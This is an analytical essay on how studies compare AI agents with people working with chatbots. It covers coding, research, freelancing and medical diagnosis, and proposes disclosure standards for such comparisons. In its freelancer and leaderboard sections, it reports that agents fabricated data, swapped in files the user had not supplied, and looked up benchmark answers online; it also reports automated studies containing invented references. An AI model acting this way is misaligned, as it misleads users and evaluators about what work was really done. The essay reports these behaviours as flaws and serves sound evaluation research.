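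METR plans to study records of how developers use AI, improve its questionnaires and continue testing agents alone. These remaining options don't involve assigning people to work without AI, and none of them replaces an experiment. Heavy users of AI may differ from other developers in skill, and METR found in its first trial that people's own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable.

A comparison between an agent and people with chatbots doesn't need a human-alone arm, and the "cyborg evals" don't have one, so it avoids the worst of this selection problem. But a similar problem can still arise. Many developers now use agents such as Claude Code at work, and some may refuse to join a study that restricts them to a chat window, just as others refused to work without AI. The remaining volunteers would rely less on agents and may be worse at using AI generally, which would make the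 agent's lead look too large.

Letting participants use their own agents would bring back people who decline to work without them, but the human-with-chatbot arm would then test people working jointly with agents. Researchers who need participants to work through chat can pay more for that condition, use a set task, and ask everyone who declines for their reason and usual tools. If most of those who decline use agents every day, the result applies mainly to people who still work through chat.

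## What have comparisons in software and research found?

Experiments in software and research have compared agents, people and combinations of the two, but the arms usually differed in more than one way. In one experiment with programmers, both arms included people.

### Chat assistant or coding agent

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot. In April and May 2025, each student completed two sessions in random order, spending 40 minutes on a task with Copilot and 40 minutes on a task of the same type with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Copilot suggests code and answers questions in a chat panel. OpenHands can also create files, run programs and fix its own errors, while the student watches and sends further instructions.

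The 20 students solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot (5 correct solutions) and 60% with OpenHands (12 correct solutions; *p* = 0.02).

Both arms included a person, so the 35-point gap compares people working jointly with an agent to people using a chat assistant, or *J* − *C* in the earlier notation. OpenHands always ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while students using Copilot's chat panel could also choose GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini. Chen and colleagues considered the models similarly capable and wanted students to use Copilot as they normally would. That is reasonable for a buyer's comparison, but a matched comparison would need the same model in both arms. The chat panel also had an agent mode, in which Copilot picks the files to change and proposes commands, so the two arms were not clearly separated.

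Some of the gap came from installing software. With Copilot, students had to install the right version of Python and the packages for the task, which took one of them about eight minutes, a fifth of the session. OpenHands did this by itself. Giving both arms a ready-made setup would have shown how much of the gap came from installation.

The experiment had no condition in which OpenHands worked alone, so it can't show whether the students made the difference. Four of the six tasks came from existing benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues picked them because OpenHands had failed them in an earlier evaluation. But an agent that fails a task once may solve it the next time. If OpenHands had a 50% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, and researchers kept only the tasks it had failed, it would still solve about half of them on a second attempt. Running OpenHands alone a few times on the same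 six tasks would have taken little effort and helped show whether it could solve them without the students.

None of the students had used a coding agent before, which favoured Copilot. On the other hand, three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands.

### The same model with and without a person

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating what a person adds to an agent. Its agents planned trips, analysed data tables and wrote the "related work" sections of research papers. In the part of the study with real people, 99 participants completed 150 sessions with an agent running on GPT-4o. The participant and the agent could both edit the shared document and message each other at any time. An autonomous agent also did each task from the opening request alone, and participants judged which result was better.

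| Task | Participants preferred the joint result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 76% to 96% |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62% to 86% |
| Related work | 66% | 53% to 79% |

These figures concern whether the person still adds anything to the agent, *J* − *A*, but they measure preferences instead of scores. They probably overstate the benefit of human skill, because the judges had helped produce one of the two results and had wishes that the autonomous agent never learned about. If a traveller hates museums and doesn't say so in the opening request, only an agent that can ask would know to leave them out. A longer opening request might have closed part of the gap without any collaboration.

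The collaborating agent also had a planning module that the autonomous agent lacked. It used the module before each step to decide whether to act, send a message or wait. In a separate set of experiments, GPT-4o played the person and had information that the agent didn't. The GPT-4o agent scored 0.408 out of 1 on data analysis by itself. Adding the simulated partner lowered the score to 0.311, and adding the module as well raised it to 0.434. The module would have been of little use to the autonomous agent, which had nobody to talk to, but Shao and colleagues could have spent similar effort on improving that agent in other ways.

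The simulated results also depend on how one scores unfinished work. Shao and colleagues scored quality only if the agent delivered something within 30 steps, and agents with a partner ran out of steps more often. Across four models and three tasks, the agent with a partner and the planning module had a higher quality score than the autonomous agent in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in only 5 if unfinished work counts as zero. For example, the average score of GPT-4o's delivered travel plans rose from 0.591 to 0.667 with a partner, but the share of requests for which it delivered a plan fell from 87.3% to 73.5%, so the average over all requests fell from 0.52 to 0.49.

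Real participants made sure that every session produced a result, so this problem doesn't affect the 86%, 74% and 66% figures. Those figures don't account for the participants' time, however. They may also understate what people could achieve with a better agent, because the agent communicated badly in 65% of the real sessions, for instance by working without telling the person what it was doing.

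Shao and colleagues had 20 professionals for travel planning and 20 for data analysis try two versions of the same agent. In one version, the person and the agent could each act at any time, while in the other they had to take turns, as in a chat. In both groups, 14 of the 20 preferred the version without turns. People who use GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot may therefore gain less from working with it, compared with the autonomous agent, than these participants did.

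Agent Laboratory, a research system from early 2025, took a person's research idea through a literature review, experiments and a written report. It worked either autonomously or in a co-pilot mode, in which a person gave feedback at each stage. Its developers reported that the feedback improved the quality of the research. This too is evidence about adding a person to an agent, not about giving a person a chatbot.

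### Three decisions left to people

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, June 2026) reported a much larger effect across 280 automated social-science studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reasoning in all of them, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In one version of the system, a person decided which question to pursue, whether the method could support a causal claim, and whether to publish. In the other, each stage led automatically to the next.

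The main experiment ran each version 25 times on each of four datasets, including the UK Biobank and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three experts judged whether each study was feasible, whether its causal reasoning was credible and whether its text matched its results. By the paper's count, 72 of the 100 studies without human decisions had a critical failure, compared with 16 of the 100 with human decisions.

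The 56-point gap combines the effect of human decisions with the effect of reliable code, although the paper's subtitle credits human oversight. According to the paper's note on the baseline, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the estimates in the version with people, while the language model wrote that code itself in the version without them. Only the version with people had AI approval agents at the decision points.

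Zhu and colleagues separated the two main differences in a smaller experiment on two of the datasets, with 20 runs in each condition. The percentages are the shares of runs that failed:

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle the data | 20% | 35% |
| The language model writes the code | 45% | 70% |

Removing the human decisions raises the failure rate by 15 percentage points when the code is fixed in advance and by 25 when the model writes it. Letting the model write the code raises the rate by 25 points with human decisions and by 35 without them. On average, human decisions account for 20 of the 50 points between the best and worst conditions, and the code accounts for 30. Each average has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, so human decisions could matter more than the code, but the results don't support crediting people with the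 whole gap. The 20 points may also include some benefit from the approval agents.

It is unclear how bad code caused so many failures. In the main experiment, the experts named data processing as the main defect in only one failed study from each version. Invented references and mismatches between text and results were far more common in the version without people. Faulty code may have led to such mismatches, or it may seem more important than it was because the groups in the second experiment were small.

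The scoring rule widened the gap further. If a person refused to publish a study because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the refusal as a success, since the flawed claim had gone no further. Studies in the version without people could not be exempted this way. In the version with people, 35 of the 100 studies failed the test of credible causal reasoning, but only 16 counted as failures. At least 19 studies with weak causal reasoning were therefore not counted as failures, presumably because a person had refused to publish them.

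If every study with weak causal reasoning counted as a failure, the failure rate would be at least 35% with people and about 72% without them. People and fixed code would still look valuable, but the gap would shrink from 56 points to 37 or less. The original rule suits an institute that mainly wants to avoid publishing something false. It makes less sense for someone who needs a finished study, because a reviewer who found a reason to reject every study would have a failure rate of zero. The experts must also sometimes have been able to tell which version they were judging, because only the version with people could produce a record that ended with a person's refusal.

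The gap was widest for the Qing-dynasty registers, where 88% of studies failed without people and 16% with them. Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign that human decisions help most with material largely unfamiliar to the model. Fixed programs might also help most there, since unfamiliar data is easy to process wrongly. The smaller experiment didn't include these registers, so it can't separate the two explanations.

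### Agents and freelancers

Some studies compare agents with workers who are free to use AI. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired three experienced freelancers for each of 16 tasks, 48 workers in all. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included predicting stock prices and designing a company's landing page. Workers could use any software. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

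The agents did worse work than the people, but much faster. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. They also cost 90.4% to 96.2% less. Some of the poor work was hard to spot. Agents made up data to produce plausible results, and when they couldn't read a file the user had supplied, they sometimes looked for a different one.

About a quarter of the workers' activities involved AI tools, so the human side was a mixture of people with and without AI. Work was 24.3% faster when people fitted AI into their usual way of doing a task, and 17.7% slower when they had it automate the task, mostly because they then had to check and debug the results. Wang and colleagues did not assign people to these ways of working, so workers may have automated tasks that would have taken them longer anyway. The developers in METR's second trial similarly chose which tasks to submit.

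Even so, the split suggests that results depend heavily on what a study means by a person with AI. A chatbot that answers questions and one that writes the whole report could have opposite effects on speed, even if both use the same model. If an average worker needs 100 minutes and an agent needs 12, a worker who is 24% faster still needs at least 75. Agents would probably still be much faster than people who use chatbots, but this would matter only if the agents' work were good enough to use.

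### When only successes count

Researchers often compare speed only on tasks that both sides completed, because a quick failure saves no time. This comparison shows how much faster an agent is when it succeeds, but it leaves out the tasks that one side failed, which tend to be harder.

A hypothetical employer has ten jobs. Six are easy and take a person one hour each, and four are hard and take five hours each, for a total of 26 hours. An agent finishes each easy job in 6 minutes and fails each hard one after 30 minutes. On the six jobs that both can do, the agent takes 90% less time than a person. If the employer tries the agent on all ten jobs and gives its failures to a person, the work takes 2.6 hours of agent time and 20 hours of human time, which is 13% less than the original 26 hours. If a person also spends 15 minutes checking each of the agent's ten results, the saving falls to about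 3%.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows the opposite distortion because it measured time only for correct solutions. These took students an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot. With OpenHands they took 12.5 minutes of the student's own time, or 27.9 minutes including the agent's work, so the agent appears slightly slower in total time. But the Copilot average comes from only 5 correct solutions, and nobody with Copilot solved either of the two data analysis tasks. If every student who failed used the full 40 minutes, the group spent about 145 minutes per correct solution with Copilot and 55 with OpenHands.

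A similar choice affects METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR sets the length of each task by averaging the times of the people who succeeded. If one person finishes in two hours, another finishes in three, and a third gives up after eight, the task counts as 2.5 hours long, even though the three people worked 13 hours to produce two solutions.

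ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The tasks the models could do were harder for people than the original figures implied. The doubling time, which measures the pace of progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

In all three cases, counting only successes helps the side that fails more often. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the success rate and the time spent on all attempts.

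### Where public models stand now

Most of the agents in these experiments are out of date. In METR's more recent assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (published 20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The models' time horizons reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In 2024, by contrast, human experts overtook the best agents within eight hours on METR's RE-Bench.

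Models still trailed people on tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

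Speeding up the slow program is the kind of task on which these agents do well, because a computer can check the output and measure the running time. The headline result doesn't show whether they would beat a programmer with a chatbot, because it doesn't specify which AI tools METR's human testers could use. Newsroom America calls them only "human testers". They were skilled, but a skilled programmer may work with or without AI.

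If the testers worked without AI, METR's result measures *A* − *H*, and the agent's lead over people with a chatbot would be smaller by whatever the chatbot adds to their scores.

If the testers could use AI, the result is closer to a comparison with people who use chatbots, but its meaning depends on when they worked. Researchers can reuse old human results each time a new model comes out, so the testers may have had chatbots a year or more older than the agent. METR's fixed-task pilot suggests that an outdated chatbot could be a serious handicap.

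Whether people had AI tools matters less for the tasks that models lost. If unaided people beat the models at judging philosophical arguments, people with a chatbot should beat them too, unless the chatbot misleads them, as it did members of the public in the UK medical trial. An agent's win over unaided people, however, doesn't show that it would also beat people with a chatbot. If the people who beat the models did have AI, some of their success may have been due to it.

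The testers' knowledge of the work also matters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the measure as it stood before the November update, reports that its testers had about five years of relevant experience on average. METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors, because the tasks are self-contained and need little background. A programmer who has maintained the slow program for years and also has a chatbot would be harder to beat. METR's result therefore supports the claim that agents match skilled newcomers on well-specified software tasks, but not yet that they match experienced staff who use chatbots.

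### Autonomy, human help or a bundle

The results can support different kinds of claim, depending on what changed between the arms:

| Comparison | What else differed | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Students with Copilot and with OpenHands | Models, tools and experience with the product | A bundle: replacing a familiar chat assistant with an agent, with a person in both arms |
| GPT-4o agent with and without a person | Planning module, information about the user's wishes | Mostly human help, including the help of stating one's wishes |
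| Social-science studies, main experiment | Who wrote the analysis code, approval agents, credit for refusals | A bundle: human decisions together with fixed code |
| Social-science studies, smaller experiment | Possibly the approval agents | Human help, but with a wide margin of error |
| Freelancers and four agents | Models, tools and whether people used AI at all | A bundle: agents in place of freelancers working as they choose |
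| METR's testers and public models | Depends on the testers' AI tools | Agents against skilled people, not necessarily people with chatbots |

None of these studies is a matched comparison of an agent with people using a chatbot, so none isolates an effect of autonomy. *CentaurEval* comes closest, but it selected tasks that leading models had mostly failed, so it is a poor guide to the usual effect.

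The evidence for human help is better. *Collaborative Gym*, Agent Laboratory and the smaller social-science experiment all suggest that people improve an agent's work, though all three used models that newer ones have overtaken. These experiments don't show that a person with a chatbot would beat the agent, because the person's contribution came on top of everything the agent could do by itself, including searching for papers and running code. A person with only a chatbot has to do much of that work too, so *J* can be well above *A* while *C* is below it.

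The bundled results are still useful to a buyer whose choice involves the same bundle. Whatever caused the 35-point gap, the experiment by Chen and colleagues would have given a manager in spring 2025 with a team of Copilot users who had never tried an agent good reason to let them try OpenHands. It would not have given the manager evidence for letting OpenHands work without them.

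## What must a report disclose for readers to judge fairness?

METR's newest result would be much easier to interpret if METR added one sentence stating which AI tools its human testers could use. Details like this are often missing. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of general-purpose models. They concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, although developers often claim "super-human" performance. Their checklist covers how researchers design and carry out a baseline and what they report.

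*HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, 47 gave a human score, but only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. Readers of the 48 that didn't state a time limit can't tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes per question.

Language research papers have similar gaps when they report people's judgments of longer texts written by models. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) checked papers from 2023 to 2025 against 20 basic reporting criteria and found that many left out important information. The true gaps are probably larger, because the reviewers gave credit for any information on a criterion, however vague.

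### What existing standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. If a developer compares a model with people, STREAM asks for three things:

- who the people were and how the researchers recruited them
- how the people scored, and how their test differed from the model's
- how the researchers elicited the people's performance

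A developer without a human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and offer another point of comparison. Under STREAM, a report should state the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

Developers don't yet do this consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found that the industry was weak at documenting elicitation. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so even a perfect report could describe an unfair test, such as one in which the developer spent three months on the model and an afternoon on the people.

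Software can do much of the record-keeping for agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared system that runs agents on nine benchmarks and records every model call, with its tokens and cost. The team made 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run, and released all the logs.

Kapoor and colleagues found problems in the logs that were not visible in the scores. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. The team discovered only after paying for the runs that a data leak in one scaffold had invalidated its results. They also found that some providers replace the model behind an endpoint without notice, so even an accurate record of the requested model may not identify the model that was used.

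### When the person also uses a model

STREAM's main checklist is for benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. The leaderboard tests agents without people. A study that includes a group of people using chatbots needs to report further information.

Readers need to know which model snapshot the agent ran on and which one was behind the chatbot people used. STREAM asks for the exact version of the model under test, but a report may treat a person's chatbot as just another resource, like a textbook, and omit its version. If people used a commercial chat product, the report should give the product's name, its settings and the dates of the sessions.

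The chat logs show how people used the model, which scores alone cannot. A low score could mean that the chatbot gave bad answers, that people left out part of the problem, or that they rejected good advice. In the UK medical trial, for example, the logs showed that people often did not use a correct condition the chatbot had named.

The report should also state how much tuning both the agent arm and the chatbot arm received. A reader who sees only that participants "had access to a chatbot" can't tell whether they also had practice, a tested interface and prompts that worked.

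Active human time is the hardest to record automatically. The leaderboard's software can count an agent's tokens, but it can't detect whether a programmer is reading an error message or taking a break. Researchers need a work log or screen recording for that.

All of this fits on one page. For an invented study of the slow program, it might look like this:

| | Agent | People with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
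| Model | Dated snapshot, high reasoning effort | Same snapshot, medium reasoning effort |
| Tools | Compiler and timing tool, no web search | Same |
| Time allowed | 8 clock hours | 8 clock hours |
| Time used, on average | 3 clock hours | 7 clock hours, 5 of them active |
| Tokens per attempt | 6 million | 2 million |
| Tuning before the test | 200 hours, 40 configurations | 12 hours, 2 interfaces |
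| Score reported | Average of 5 runs per program | Average of 24 people |
| Logs | Public | Counts public, text available to an auditor |

Readers can easily see that the agent received far more tuning, but the effect of the different reasoning efforts is less obvious. In the leaderboard's experiments, higher effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons, so the agent's setting may not have helped it. The researchers could check by also running the agent at medium effort.

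### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a good test of these items because its developers published two versions of the comparison with physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, June 2025) describes a simulation based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO and the physicians each start with a two- or three-sentence summary, then ask questions, order tests and commit to a diagnosis. One language model answers from the full case file, and another grades the diagnosis.

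MAI-DxO has a single model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026 and included a second set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new scores.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science* paper, October 2026 |
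|---|---|---|
| Cases | 304 complex cases for the AI, 56 of them for physicians | 304 complex cases and a set of emergency cases |
| What physicians could use | No outside resources | Textbooks and online references in one condition, neither in another |
| Physicians, complex cases | 19.9% | 36% with references, 22% without |
| MAI-DxO, complex cases | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on the configuration | 83% |
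| Emergency cases | Not included | MAI-DxO 80%, physicians 47% |
| Physicians with a chatbot | None | None among the reported conditions |

The rules for physicians changed the headline comparison more than any improvement in the AI did. The preprint's abstract describes MAI-DxO as four times as accurate as physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports "more than twice" for the *Science* paper (83% against 36%). 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) gives 3.7 times in its subheading because it compares the same 83% with the 22% that physicians scored without references. All three figures are accurate, but a reader who doesn't know which resources the physicians could use might think they conflict.

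The preprint does well on STREAM's items for human baselines. It describes 21 generalist physicians in the US and UK, who had a median of 12 years' experience and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. It gives their average score and the best individual score, 41%. It also explains that they couldn't use search engines because they might have found the published cases and their answers. Nori and colleagues barred language models to measure the physicians' own ability.

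These details let a reader find differences between the two sides. For example, physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while MAI-DxO's headline scores cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so this difference probably made MAI-DxO's lead look smaller than it was.

Other differences favoured the AI. Its developers could use the other 248 cases to improve the system, whereas physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right. Physicians had no time limit, but they were asked to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The configuration that scored 85.5% also combined the conclusions of several simulated panels, while each physician worked alone.

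The later study made the human side more realistic by allowing references. According to 박, physicians could use internet search, and Nori and colleagues had pointed out in the preprint that some search engines show AI-generated summaries. Unless the researchers blocked these summaries, some physicians may have had a little help from a language model. A report should state whether AI summaries were available, because the term "online references" doesn't make this clear.

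### What the extra arm would add

The *Science* results support the claim that MAI-DxO solves these simulated cases far more often than a generalist working alone with reference materials. They also support a claim about the simulated panel's effect, because Microsoft tested the same models with and without it. With a short prompt and no panel, GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the complex cases (Сизов, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, 2026). The panel raised that score by about four points and reduced the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from $8,400. It raised GPT-5.5's score from 72% to almost 87%. The panel did not improve either model's accuracy much on emergency cases.

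Most of MAI-DxO's lead over physicians therefore comes from the underlying model, which a physician could also consult in a chat window. If *C* is the score that physicians would get with GPT-5, the lead divides as follows:

83 − 36 = (*C* − 36) + (83 − *C*) = 47.

A physician who passed every test result to GPT-5 and followed all its suggestions should score about 79%. In that case, access to the model would account for 43 of the 47 points, and MAI-DxO would lead a physician with a chatbot by 4. If physicians gained only 2 points from the chatbot, as in the 2023 trial with GPT-4, MAI-DxO would still lead by 45. Readers can't tell from the study's design which of these cases is closer to the truth.

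A hospital deciding whether to buy MAI-DxO or give its physicians GPT-5 needs that extra arm, as does anyone claiming that the system does better than doctors who use AI. Other claims need different evidence. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the physicians were not specialists working together, as they might on cases this difficult. The complex cases also include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

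The extra arm would have been practical because physicians already typed their questions into a text chat, so the researchers could have added a second window with the same model and no web search. That model could not have given physicians the published answers unless it had memorised them, which is less likely for the most recent cases.

It would not have been very expensive either. The preprint's 764 human diagnoses took about 150 hours, which would cost $15,000 at $100 an hour. A smaller arm of 100 diagnoses at 20 minutes each would take 33 hours and cost about $3,300. The 95% margin of error would be about ±10 points, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between physicians. That is easily precise enough to distinguish 79% from 38%, though not from 83%.

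Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare MAI-DxO's assessments with physicians' independent ones, according to EconoTimes. Physicians may already use chatbots at work, so the researchers should record which AI tools each one used. Otherwise, the study could combine results from unaided and AI-assisted physicians into a single human score.

### When matching is impossible

Sometimes researchers can't give the agent and the chatbot users the same model. A company may sell its newest model only as an agent, or a provider may have retired the model version that participants used. In these cases, researchers can report a matched comparison using an older model alongside a comparison using the best model available to each side.

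In the earlier invented example, the report should state that the agent was 6 points behind when both sides used the older model and 7 points ahead when each side used the best product on sale.

The report should also state how large an unmeasured advantage would have to be to reverse the result. Let *D* be the measured lead, *m* its 95% margin of error and *b* the part of the lead that comes from an unmatched condition. The corrected lead is

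*D* − *b*.

The agent's lead, *D*, is no longer statistically clear once its unfair advantage, *b*, reaches *D* − *m*, where *m* is the margin of error. The lead disappears when *b* reaches *D*. If the agent leads by 7 points with a margin of 4, an advantage of 3 points puts the result in doubt and one of 7 points removes the lead. The newer model improved the agent's result by 13 points. If it had improved people's results by just over half as much, they would have won.

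To match MAI-DxO, physicians would need a chatbot to raise their scores by 47 points on the complex cases or 33 on the emergency cases. Gains in the earlier medical trials ranged from 2 points for US physicians in 2023 to 45 for students diagnosing rheumatology cases. Those trials used other tasks and models, so they are only a rough guide, but the emergency result looks easier to overturn than the complex-case result.

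The models' scores alone support the same conclusion. The panel made little difference on emergency cases, so a physician who simply followed the chatbot's advice might do about as well as MAI-DxO. On the complex cases, that physician would trail it by about 4 points with GPT-5 and 15 with GPT-5.5. Correcting some of the model's mistakes could raise the physician's score, while overruling it when it was right would lower the score.

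If several conditions differ, researchers should consider them together. A newer model that adds 4 points and extra tuning that adds another 4 would together account for a 7-point lead, though neither would alone. Researchers can leave out differences that clearly hurt the winner. For example, the 56 recent cases were easier for the AI, but this doesn't undermine MAI-DxO's lead, because a comparison on those cases alone would probably have made the lead larger.

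If a plausible advantage could reverse the result, the claim has to be narrower. For the slow program, the researchers could write that "the best agent on sale in November saved more running time than programmers with the best chatbot on sale", but not that autonomous agents outperform people with chatbots. The title and abstract should contain the narrow version, because many readers, including journalists, won't read the limitations.

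### Cost and privacy

The main objection to full matching and disclosure is that they are too demanding. Expert time is expensive, and a small team faced with a long list of requirements might drop the human arm. Chat logs can contain patients' details or an employer's code. Removing names may not be enough, since a former colleague could recognise a program from a few lines. Participants who know that strangers will read their chats may also avoid asking basic questions, and so get less help from the chatbot.

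These are good reasons not to publish every conversation, but they don't apply to most of the one-page table. Researchers already know the snapshot, settings, time limits and instructions, and writing them down takes almost no effort and doesn't identify any participant.

Instead of the full text, researchers can publish a few facts about each session: the number of messages and tokens, whether the person gave the chatbot the whole problem, whether the chatbot suggested a correct answer, and whether the person accepted that answer. These facts would be enough to show where people lost points in a trial like the one in the UK, although readers would have to trust how the researchers coded the sessions.

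An independent auditor can check that coding. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for details that could help someone make a weapon. The developer would leave them out of the public report but show them to a third party, whose statement would appear in the report. An auditor wouldn't have to read every chat log. If a random sample of 60 sessions contains no coding errors, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all sessions contain one.

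The auditor should examine the agent's logs with the same questions. If only the agent's logs are public, outsiders will find its shortcuts and leaked answers but miss similar problems among the human participants, such as someone finding the solution online.

Researchers can also vary access based on how sensitive the material is. Nori, Daswani and colleagues openly publish the code, prompts and five synthetic cases on *SDBench*, the website for Microsoft's benchmark. Researchers need a licence for the journal cases, and must complete training and accept a data agreement to use the hospital records. A study of programmers could avoid much of the problem by using open-source programs and fresh chat accounts, so that participants have little reason to enter anything private.

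The cost of matching is harder to avoid, but researchers can limit it by estimating how much each difference might affect the result and spending their money on those that could change who wins. With a lead of 47 points, giving physicians a slightly more convenient interface is unlikely to change that, but giving them a chatbot might. If there is money for only one more condition, even on a third of the cases, it should test physicians with the chatbot.
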